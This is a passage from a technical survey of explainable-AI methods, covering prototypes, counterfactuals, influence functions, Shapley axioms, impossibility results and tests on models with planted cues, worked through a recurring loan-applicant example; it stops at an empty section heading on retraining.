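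During training, the software adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong classifications and rewards the network when each image has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and when the image's patches stay far from the prototypes of other species. At this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that has no matching picture. The software therefore replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. It then readjusts the weights that turn similarities into scores.

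The network uses these comparisons to reach its output, so they cannot have been invented afterwards. But a user who sees only some of them can still draw the wrong conclusion. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
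|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network labels them differently, but "royal beak" is the strongest match in both, so an explanation that shows only the strongest match is identical for the two images. Soria and colleagues propose showing enough comparisons to guarantee the output, which may be more than the fixed number ProtoPNet displays.

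The highlighted region can also mislead. A patch's embedding may carry information from elsewhere in the photograph, so *ProtoQuant* (2026) tests for this by altering only the pixels outside the region and measuring how far the similarity score falls. A large fall means the match did not depend on the highlighted region alone. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes another fault, prototype collapse, in which several prototypes settle on the same region, so a user may count one piece of evidence several times.

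A prototype can represent part of an example, such as a bird's beak, or the whole example. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, distinguishes "part-based" prototypes, which are regions of a scan, from "case-based" ones, which represent whole patients. The survey also describes some networks that use prototypes whose meaning nobody can observe. These networks compare inputs with prototypes internally but provide no examples to show a user.

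These explanations require a developer to train the network this way from the start, so a lender cannot add them to a model it already uses. The lender could still run MMD-critic on its existing records.

### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected, without describing the model's internal logic. If f is the model, x the original input and y′ the output the person wants, the software looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

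λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the output is from the target, and d measures how far the input has moved. The software starts with random values for x′ and adjusts them to make the total smaller, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Training a model works in much the same way, except that the weights change and the input stays fixed. The search can stop at an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

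Our applicant reaches even odds if her debt falls from 20 to 11.2 or if her income rises from 30 to 52. The lender approves only applicants above even odds, so she would need to do slightly better than this. Measured in thousands of dollars, the debt counterfactual is nearer, because it requires a change of 8.8 rather than 22.

However, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much the feature usually varies. They measure this by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a case from the median:

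d(x, x′) = |change in income| / MAD of income + |change in debt| / MAD of debt

If the MAD is 20 for income and 5 for debt, the change in income counts as 22/20 = 1.1 and the change in debt as 8.8/5 = 1.76, so the income counterfactual is nearer. This holds whenever the MAD for income is more than 2.5 times the MAD for debt. The lender's choice of scale therefore decides which advice the applicant receives, just as the choice of reference decided which feature got most of the blame in the Shapley values.

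Wachter and colleagues show that an unsuitable scale can produce unrealistic results. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's race, earlier grade-point average and score on the entrance exam (the LSAT). For a student with an average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would raise the predicted grade to the mean. Without scaling, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, far above the usual maximum of about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. It changed the average more because averages span a much smaller range than exam scores. When they scaled by the MAD, the average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

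A useful counterfactual should change few features, which the formula encourages by adding up absolute changes. If the lender used Euclidean distance on the raw figures instead, the nearest counterfactual would raise our applicant's income to 33.0 and cut her debt to 12.4, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones. This hardly matters with two features, but if there were two hundred, she could be told to make two hundred small changes. Fewer changes are not always better, though, and Keane and colleagues cite user tests in which people preferred counterfactuals with two or three.

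The altered case should also be plausible. In the law school data, race took only the values 0 and 1, but the search produced values such as −0.3. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. In a diabetes example, they kept every feature within the range found in the data. Even so, values that are individually possible may never occur together.

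Keane and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by starting from real cases. The software looks for pairs of past cases that have different outcomes and differ in at most two features. It finds the pair most similar to the applicant and gives her the approved case's values for the features that differ. For example, the lender may have refused someone with an income of 32 and debts of 21 and approved someone with the same income and debts of 9. Giving our applicant debts of 9 produces log-odds of 0.55, so she would be approved. The figure of 9 comes from a real person, but it is lower than necessary, since she would be approved with any debts below 11.2.

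Finally, the changes should be feasible. One counterfactual in the diabetes example specified a different insulin level, which a patient cannot directly choose. Wachter and colleagues suggest accounting for which features a person can change and offering several different counterfactuals rather than only the nearest. Their basic search still treats features as independent, so it can raise someone's income without adjusting the other features that a new job would affect. They defend this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where one mistyped figure doesn't alter the others. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check data, but it is weaker when they are used to advise people on what to do next.

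Counterfactuals can also show that a decision depends on a protected characteristic. Two of the five students in the law school example were Black, and for both of them the search changed race to white as part of reaching the average predicted grade. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the output.

A related type of example, the semi-factual, shows a change that would *not* have altered the output. Even if our applicant had owed only 12, the lender would still have refused her. Knowing this could save her from making a sacrifice slightly too small to change the decision.

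Wachter and colleagues' search uses the model's gradients, so running it requires access to the model's internals. The method based on pairs requires only past cases and the ability to run the model. Applicants don't need access to the model to receive either kind of explanation.

### Influence functions

Counterfactuals change the input while keeping the model the same. Influence functions estimate what the model would have output if one training case had been missing.

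The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to delete it and retrain the model. This works for any type of model. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* applies it to a model that predicts the sex of penguins, which meant retraining 222 times, once for each bird in the data. Deleting the most influential penguin changed the predicted probabilities by 1.2 percentage points on average. A list of influential penguins is hard to learn from, so the chapter fits a small decision tree to find what they have in common. Many of them have deep bills. Retraining can be slow, however. If training takes a day, retraining for each of 1,000 cases takes almost three years.

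Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid retraining by adapting a technique from statistics. They calculate how the weights would respond to a tiny change in how much one training case counts, then extrapolate to removing it completely. For a model trained on n cases, the estimate is

change in weights from removing z ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits case z. Its gradient, ∇L(z), is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss over all training cases curves as the weights change. Multiplying by H⁻¹ amounts to dividing by this curvature.

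The smallest possible illustration is a model with one weight, which it outputs as its prediction for everybody. If the training data are 10, 12, 14 and 24 and the loss is the squared error, the best weight is the mean, 15. Removing 24 leaves a mean of 12, so the true change is −3. The influence estimate takes these steps:

- The gradient of (weight − 24)² is 2 × (15 − 24) = −18.
- The Hessian of the squared error is 2, and −18/2 = −9.
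- There are four training cases, so the estimated change is −9/4 = −2.25.

The estimate has the right direction but is a quarter too small. It divides −9 by 4, the original number of cases, but three cases remain after the deletion, so the correct value is −9/3 = −3. With 1,000 cases, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

To find the effect on a particular output, Koh and Liang combine the change in the weights with the gradient for the case they want to explain:

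change in loss on test case from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the model would fit the test case worse without z, and a negative result means that it would fit better.

When a model has many weights, the Hessian sets the scale and also reflects what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training cases. Suppose nearly all of the lender's past borrowers owed about 15. Their records barely constrain the weight on debt, so a single borrower who owed 60 and defaulted could shift it a lot. If the lender had thousands of borrowers with widely varying debts, their records would constrain the weight more tightly, and the same borrower would shift it much less.

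The Hessian is also the main obstacle to using the formula on large models, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. The loan model has three weights, counting the constant, so its Hessian has nine entries, but a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix by calculating its effect on one list of numbers at a time, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They estimate H⁻¹∇L(test) by repeating this calculation on randomly chosen training cases. They need to do this only once for each test case, and can then reuse the result for every training case. Their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

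Even this takes too much computation for language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations that need less. GradSim, the crudest, leaves out curvature and scores a training case by how similar its gradient is to that of the output being explained. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients, in separate blocks. K-FAC builds an approximate Hessian for each layer from much smaller matrices, and is in theory the most faithful of the three.

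Even with better approximations, the formula would still assume that training has found the weights with the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions, because developers stop training early and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual fixes make the formula computable, but it then estimates something slightly different from the effect of deleting a case and retraining. Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because its results vary with random choices made during training.

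Influence functions require the model's weights, its loss gradients and the training data, which is more access than any other method in this section needs. An applicant or outside auditor could therefore rarely compute them without the lender's help. They also don't work for forests of decision trees, which don't have such gradients.

### Resemblance and cause

The cases most similar to an input are often not the ones that produced the output. In the example with the mean, the prediction is 15 and the closest training case is 14. Removing 14 moves the prediction only to 15.33, the smallest change from any single deletion. Removing 24, the case furthest from the prediction, has the largest effect.

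Koh and Liang found the same thing in a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images correctly labelled 7 made the model *less* likely to recognise a particular 7. As inputs to the model, they were very different from the test image, so training on them moved its weights in the wrong direction for that image. A search for similar images would not have revealed this effect.

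Influence functions aim to trace an output back to the training cases that helped cause it, but nearest neighbours don't show this connection. A neighbour may not have been in the training data at all. If the lender shows our applicant that the model also refused Ben, she learns that it treats the two alike, but not whether Ben's application helped to shape the model.

The difference also affects how researchers should read test results. Hanawa and colleagues require the top-ranked training case to belong to the class that the model predicted, since an explanation such as "this is a cat because that dog was similar" would put users off. The basic influence function met this requirement only 37% of the time. This makes it a poor way to find similar examples that convince users, but the result isn't evidence that the method misidentified causes, because a dog in the training data can affect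 how a model classifies a cat.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested whether attribution methods find the documents that taught a model a fact or only documents that resemble the question. They trained a language model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They also added distractors, which copied the wording of the test questions but concerned other functions. Comparing the model's internal representations did poorly at finding the documents responsible. The distractors also misled methods based on influence functions, which are designed to find causes but can still select documents that merely resemble the question. A plain keyword search did well, but only because each invented function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the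 documents that taught it.

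## What can be proved about each kind

Proofs can establish what a reader may safely infer from an explanation. They all rest on assumptions, and several of the results below change completely under different assumptions.

### The axioms behind Shapley values

The main theoretical argument for Shapley values is Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one set of additive contributions has certain desirable properties. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) lists three such properties. As before, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i.

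- **Local accuracy.** The contributions add up to the whole difference from the reference: φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets φᵢ = 0.
- **Consistency.** Suppose a second model has outputs v′ and contributions φ′. If v′(S with i) − v′(S) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S) for every S, then φ′ᵢ ≥ φᵢ. In words, a feature that makes at least as much difference in the second model must get at least as large a contribution there.

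*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* adds "efficiency", which is another name for local accuracy. Both lists omit symmetry, which requires that two features get the same contribution if they make the same difference in every combination. Without symmetry, the lender could always change income before debt, which gives −0.462 for income and −0.179 for debt. These figures add up to −0.641, as required, and the fixed-order method also meets the other conditions. Symmetry rules out this method and leaves only the average over all orders.

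The theorem assumes v is given, but as *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* notes, someone must first choose how to treat missing features. Our applicant's income received an attribution of −0.406 with one reference applicant and −0.058 with another, and both attributions satisfy every axiom.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Imagine two models with a single feature x. The output of model A rises steadily, while the output of model B climbs to 2 halfway and then falls:

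A(x) = x

B(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If the reference is 0 and the input is 1, local accuracy forces the attribution to be 1 for both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases model A's output to 1.1 and decreases model B's to 0.8.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete (another name for local accuracy) and linear, which means that when a model adds up separate parts, its attributions add up in the same way. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising x slightly would raise or lower the output, and applies some rule to the attributions to decide. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of being right when the output would rise, and specificity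 its chance of being right when the output would fall, each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the explanation and answers "rise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which also add up to 1. So in the worst case, the attributions are no better than guessing. In the example, this is because any rule receives the same number for A and B and must therefore give the same answer for both. Extra features don't help because, by linearity, adding the same function of other features to both models doesn't change the attribution for x.

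The proof applies only to a class of models flexible enough to include shapes like B. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, but the loan formula does not. Our applicant's income differs from the first reference applicant's by −20 and contributes −2 to the log-odds, so anyone can recover the weight of 0.1 by dividing −2 by −20.

The theorem also concerns the worst model in the class, so it does not show how much better than a coin toss attributions usually are. It does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and correctly gives 1 for A and −2 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model to find out. If our applicant asks what would happen if she earned slightly more, the lender should enter the higher income into the model rather than compute Shapley values.

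### Two correct explanations of one output

Camburu and colleagues show that two feature-based explanations can differ even when both are right. Their toy model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

A review that calls a film both "good" and "nice" scores 0.7. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that produces the same output by itself and has no smaller part that does:

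m(S) = m(x), and m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every smaller S′ inside S

For this review, the subset is just "nice". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which has a value above zero because the model would have used it if "nice" had been missing. For a second review, containing "nice" and "very good", the subset is "very" and "good". Yet "nice", which is outside the subset, has a Shapley value of 0.367, about three times the 0.116 for "very".

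A sufficient subset describes what was enough for this output, while Shapley values average over what the model would have done with less information. Measured on the decision alone, the refused applicant's income and debt each contributed −0.5, because either was enough to turn the reference applicant's approval into a refusal. The Shapley values would be the same if the lender refused only people who were worse on both features. But she has to fix both problems under the first rule and only one under the second. The sufficient subsets distinguish the two rules, since the first has two subsets of one feature each and the second has one subset of two features.

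Sufficient subsets can also leave out relevant information. Another toy model adds up a beer review's scores for appearance (1), smell (0.6) and taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal subset contains only the words about appearance, so a reader would not learn that smell and taste had cancelled out. The Shapley values include all three aspects but do not make the cancellation clear either. Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both explanations, from which a reader could infer the cancellation.

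Features that nearly duplicate each other cause a further problem. Suppose the lender records both income and tax paid. One training run might produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on tax. A faithful ranking must order the two features differently for each model, but a stable ranking must order them the same way. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, so it allows no ties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. An applicant could therefore get a different main reason for her refusal after routine retraining, even though both letters were accurate.

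A correct attribution can also mislead a reader about the world outside the model. Suppose recorded income includes refunds of work expenses, and the model subtracts the refunds to recover a person's real pay. The refunds then get a non-zero weight, even though they may have no relationship with repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to such features. A regulator should not take a feature's importance as proof that it predicts default.

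### How far cases constrain a model

Any finite set of cases is compatible with infinitely many models. If f is the lender's model, x₁ to xₙ are the cases it shows, and d is distance, then

g(x) = f(x) + c × d(x, x₁) × … × d(x, xₙ)

agrees with f on every case shown, because one of the distances is zero there. Everywhere else it can differ by any amount, since c can be any number. Showing more cases doesn't change this. The reader can infer something about a new applicant only by assuming something about the model.

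A mild assumption is that the output cannot change too fast. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

In the loan model, a difference of a thousand dollars in income or debt changes the log-odds by at most 0.25, so L is 0.25 if distance is the total difference in income and debt. Ben's log-odds are −0.7, so the model must refuse anyone within 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 thousand dollars of him. Ana's are 0.3, so it must approve anyone within 1.2 thousand dollars of her. Our applicant is 15 thousand dollars from Ben and 10 thousand from Ana. From Ana's case, she can infer only that her log-odds lie between −2.2 and 2.8, and Ben's case gives an even wider range, so she can't tell from either case whether she will get the loan.

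The number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any one feature, and L is 1. To guarantee every output to within ε = 0.1, the lender needs (L/2ε)^d = 5^d cases. That is 25 cases for two features, 9,765,625 for ten, and a 140-digit number for two hundred.

A stronger assumption can greatly reduce this. If our applicant knows that the log-odds are a weighted sum of income and debt, she can recover the whole formula from the log-odds of the same cases as before: Ana's, Ben's and her own. She and Ana differ only in debt, by 10, and their log-odds differ by 2.5, so the weight on debt is −0.25. Comparing herself with Ben gives the weight on income.

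Such assumptions also make attributions more informative. If a reader knows that the output cannot change faster than x does, an attribution of 1 in the earlier example rules out model B and leaves only the straight line between 0 and 1.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, calculate how much a collection of counterfactuals reveals. The straight line from an applicant to her nearest counterfactual meets the boundary between refusal and approval at a right angle, so each counterfactual also gives the boundary's direction at that point. If the approved region is convex (without dents) and its boundary is smooth, the share of applicants whose decisions an outsider would get wrong shrinks roughly in proportion to

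n^(−2/(d − 1))

for a large number n of counterfactuals and d features. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many counterfactuals with two features, but 32 times as many with eleven.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The axioms for Shapley values single out one method, but those for counterfactuals do not. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states nine conditions and proves that there are seven combinations of them that no method can satisfy for every model. For instance, no method can always supply a non-empty explanation, give the same one to everybody with the same decision, and recommend only values that the person does not already have. "Reduce your debts to 9" works for our applicant, but somebody who earns 20 may already owe 9 and still be refused. The compatible conditions lead to five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing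 methods produce the same type, a change that would alter one person's outcome if everything else about her stayed the same.

Even when the goal is clear, finding a counterfactual can be hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results. Algorithms can find the nearest counterfactual efficiently for linear models and single decision trees. For neural networks and forests of trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a linear model, if the lender uses a neural network to judge plausibility.

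Artelt and colleagues also prove that even approximate answers are hard to find. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises a total that combines the error in the output with the size of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, forests of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs translate a logic puzzle into a model, so that a good enough counterfactual would solve the puzzle.

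These proofs assume yes-or-no features and concern the hardest models. Artelt and colleagues note that the question is largely open for continuous features such as income, and that the imperfect searches used in practice often return useful answers. The lender can also offer any approved past applicant as a valid counterfactual, but it cannot always promise the smallest change.

This is not a reason to prefer sufficient subsets, because finding the smallest one for a neural network belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be even harder.

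### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions are supposed to estimate what would happen if developers deleted a training case and retrained the model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that in neural networks they mostly estimate something else. The paper divides the gap between the estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors, which arise because the formula treats a curved response as a straight line and the software solves the resulting equations only roughly. The other three are larger and arise because the formula estimates a different quantity from the effect of retraining.

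First, a network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different weights, whereas the formula starts from the existing ones. Second, developers add a "damping" term to make the formula computable, and this term keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

The third difference arises because developers usually stop training early. In the example with training data 10, 12, 14 and 24, suppose training stopped when the weight was 13. Retraining fully without 24 would give 12, a change of −1. But further training on all four cases would have raised the weight to 15, so the −1 combines +2 from extra training with −3 from the deletion. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance for anyone who wants to know what one case contributed.

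They therefore define a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the weights that minimise

average of D(new output, old output) − (1/n) × L(z) + (λ/2) × ‖new weights − old weights‖²

The average runs over the training cases. D measures how far the model's outputs have moved, which for squared error is the squared difference. The middle term removes the effect of case z, and the last term is the damping. When λ = 2, removing the training case 24 moves the weight from its fully trained value of 15 to 13.7, whereas retraining would move it to 12.

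In five networks trained on images of handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. For logistic regression, the type of model the lender uses, all five discrepancies were small, provided that training had finished and included a penalty on large weights.

An influence score for a neural network therefore estimates how the model would respond if it had to fit one case less well while otherwise changing as little as possible. Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for finding mislabelled data. A regulator cannot rely on it to determine whether a lender would have made the same decision without a particular set of records. Sindlinger and colleagues note that even exact deletion, done one case at a time, can miss the effect of a group. If the model learned the same thing from two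 nearly identical loans, deleting just one may change very little.

Researchers have since adopted several targets. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates against the PBRF, while *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) estimates how deletion changes the whole range of models that training might produce. Other methods follow training step by step and estimate the effect of skipping a case at one step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the error in such methods to formulas that assume a simpler training algorithm than developers now use.

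### Auditing one feature

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) compares the two kinds of explanation on one task, in which an auditor wants to know whether a hidden model uses a certain feature. The auditor submits inputs, and the model's owner returns the outputs with honest explanations.

For a linear model, the auditor needs only one counterfactual. If the owner measures straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has no weight. Our applicant's counterfactual raised income by 3.0 to 33.0 and cut debts by 7.6 to 12.4, so she learns that debt counts about 2.5 times as much as income.

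This depends on both the distance measure and linearity. With the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the nearest counterfactual raised only income. An auditor applying the same test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores debt.

Anchors do much worse in theory. The owner can return anchors that are true but cover only inputs whose outputs the auditor could already infer, so the auditor needs about as many queries as she would with no explanations. But an owner who isn't trying to be unhelpful will rarely return such anchors. In an experiment on census income data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate a linear model's weights to a given accuracy.

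For decision trees, the explanation is the path of conditions an input follows. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the tree's size. On the same census data, a tree with 1,158 nodes took 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing without explanations.

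## Tests on models where the right answer is known

The proofs above mostly concern worst cases, so researchers also need to measure how explanation methods perform on ordinary models. Faithfulness measures are not enough on their own, because Shanklin and colleagues showed that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose correct explanation they already know.

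Suppose researchers add a meaningless code to a lender's records, give code 9 to every borrower who defaulted, and train a new model. It will probably learn to refuse anyone with code 9. They can check this by changing the code to 9 on other applications and counting how many approvals become refusals. If the model does rely on the code, feature attribution for a refused applicant with code 9 should attribute most of the refusal to the code, and training data attribution should point to past loans with code 9.

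### Destroying what the model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a weaker version of this idea. They had no correct heatmap for a photograph to compare against, but a heatmap that explains a model should change when the model does. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

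The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A developer could easily find such a heatmap convincing, because tracing a bird's outline also marks the bird's location in the image.

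With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible in the picture after several layers had been randomized, partly because the formula multiplies the gradients by the pixel values. But the picture did not show that the signs of the attributions were scrambled, or that their rank correlation with the original ones had fallen to zero almost immediately.

These results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. Passing isn't strong evidence either, since a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. The random-network comparison that Hanawa and colleagues used for similar examples has the same weakness.

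### Planted cues in images

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained flawed classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

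They first checked that each flaw was present. They added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. They classified a model as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The correct heatmap for a flawed model highlights only the cue. The researchers scored how closely real heatmaps matched it on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. They also scored the heatmaps of normal models, which ignored the tag, on the same tagged images. For the hand X-rays, the averages were:

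| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag when the model used it, but also the most likely to highlight it when the model did not. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

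The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "hospital tag". It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers checked for them, and it raised fewer false alarms. It did not detect reliance on the blur, even when they checked for it. When they checked only for legitimate medical concepts, the results for flawed and normal models looked alike.

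The example-based method ranked training images with influence functions. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But it is hard for a developer to pick a test image with the cue without already suspecting the cue. The top-ranked images can also be falsely reassuring, because more of them belong to the same class as the test image when the model relies on the cue.

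The same paper reports a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. People who had not been warned about possible cues gave a flawed model a median rating of 3 if they saw any of the explanations and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. People who saw influential training images gave both flawed and normal models a median rating of 3, so the examples did not help them distinguish the two.

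In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. On their own simple images, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct heatmap. They propose training a second classifier to predict from an explanation alone whether it came from a flawed model. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models and kept 30 of each to test the classifier. An accuracy of 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information. On this measure, noise scored close to 0.5 and an idealised heatmap scored 0.82.

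In tests with real methods, explanations often contained substantial information about planted cues that people cannot see. This suggests that software could inspect explanations better than people do. However, the classifier in these tests learned from explanations of models with the same cue as the models it was tested on. A developer who doesn't know the flaw could not train such a classifier.

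Researchers can also obtain a known answer by intervening on a model directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) increased or decreased 116 internal features of a language model and measured how the output changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of each feature's effect. They did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down, a question on which Bilodeau and colleagues proved such methods can fail. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

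### Tracing invented facts

For training data attribution, the known answer is a set of documents. Yu and colleagues' invented functions are part of their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which lets them change one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on their own documents to teach it both the functions and some rules for sorting objects, such as which queue a stalled vehicle joins.

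They then asked the model about each fact in new wording and scored the attribution methods by recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top 50.

TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, had a recall of about 0.9 on the functions when a single document taught each fact, but below 0.1 when 50 documents did. The recall of EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. These drops are a serious weakness, because ordinary training data repeat many facts in different words. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35, and none exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. Keyword search did well on the sorting rules too, again because of their distinctive words.

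Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two standard choices. One is the loss. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual loss for a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p. Yu and colleagues replaced it with −log[p/(1 − p)]. The derivatives of these two with respect to p are −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)], so

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of new loss

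If the model gives a token 99% probability, the token's gradient under the usual loss is only 1% as large as under the new loss. A model that has learned a fact well gives high probability to the words that state it, so those words contribute almost nothing to the calculation under the usual loss.

The other choice is to average over the whole document. If ten tokens out of 200 state the fact, the other 190 can outweigh them, so Yu and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many distractors, the simplest gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens alone raised this to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

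The new loss also helped on a separate benchmark, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found more important documents. With the most documents removed, the new loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Keeping only the top tokens changed the results on this benchmark by at most six points, so the evidence for changing the loss is stronger than the evidence for selecting tokens. Someone who selects tokens on a real model must also choose how many to keep without known answers as a guide. All the answers in CATT were single tokens, so the results may not apply to long responses.

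### Removing data and retraining

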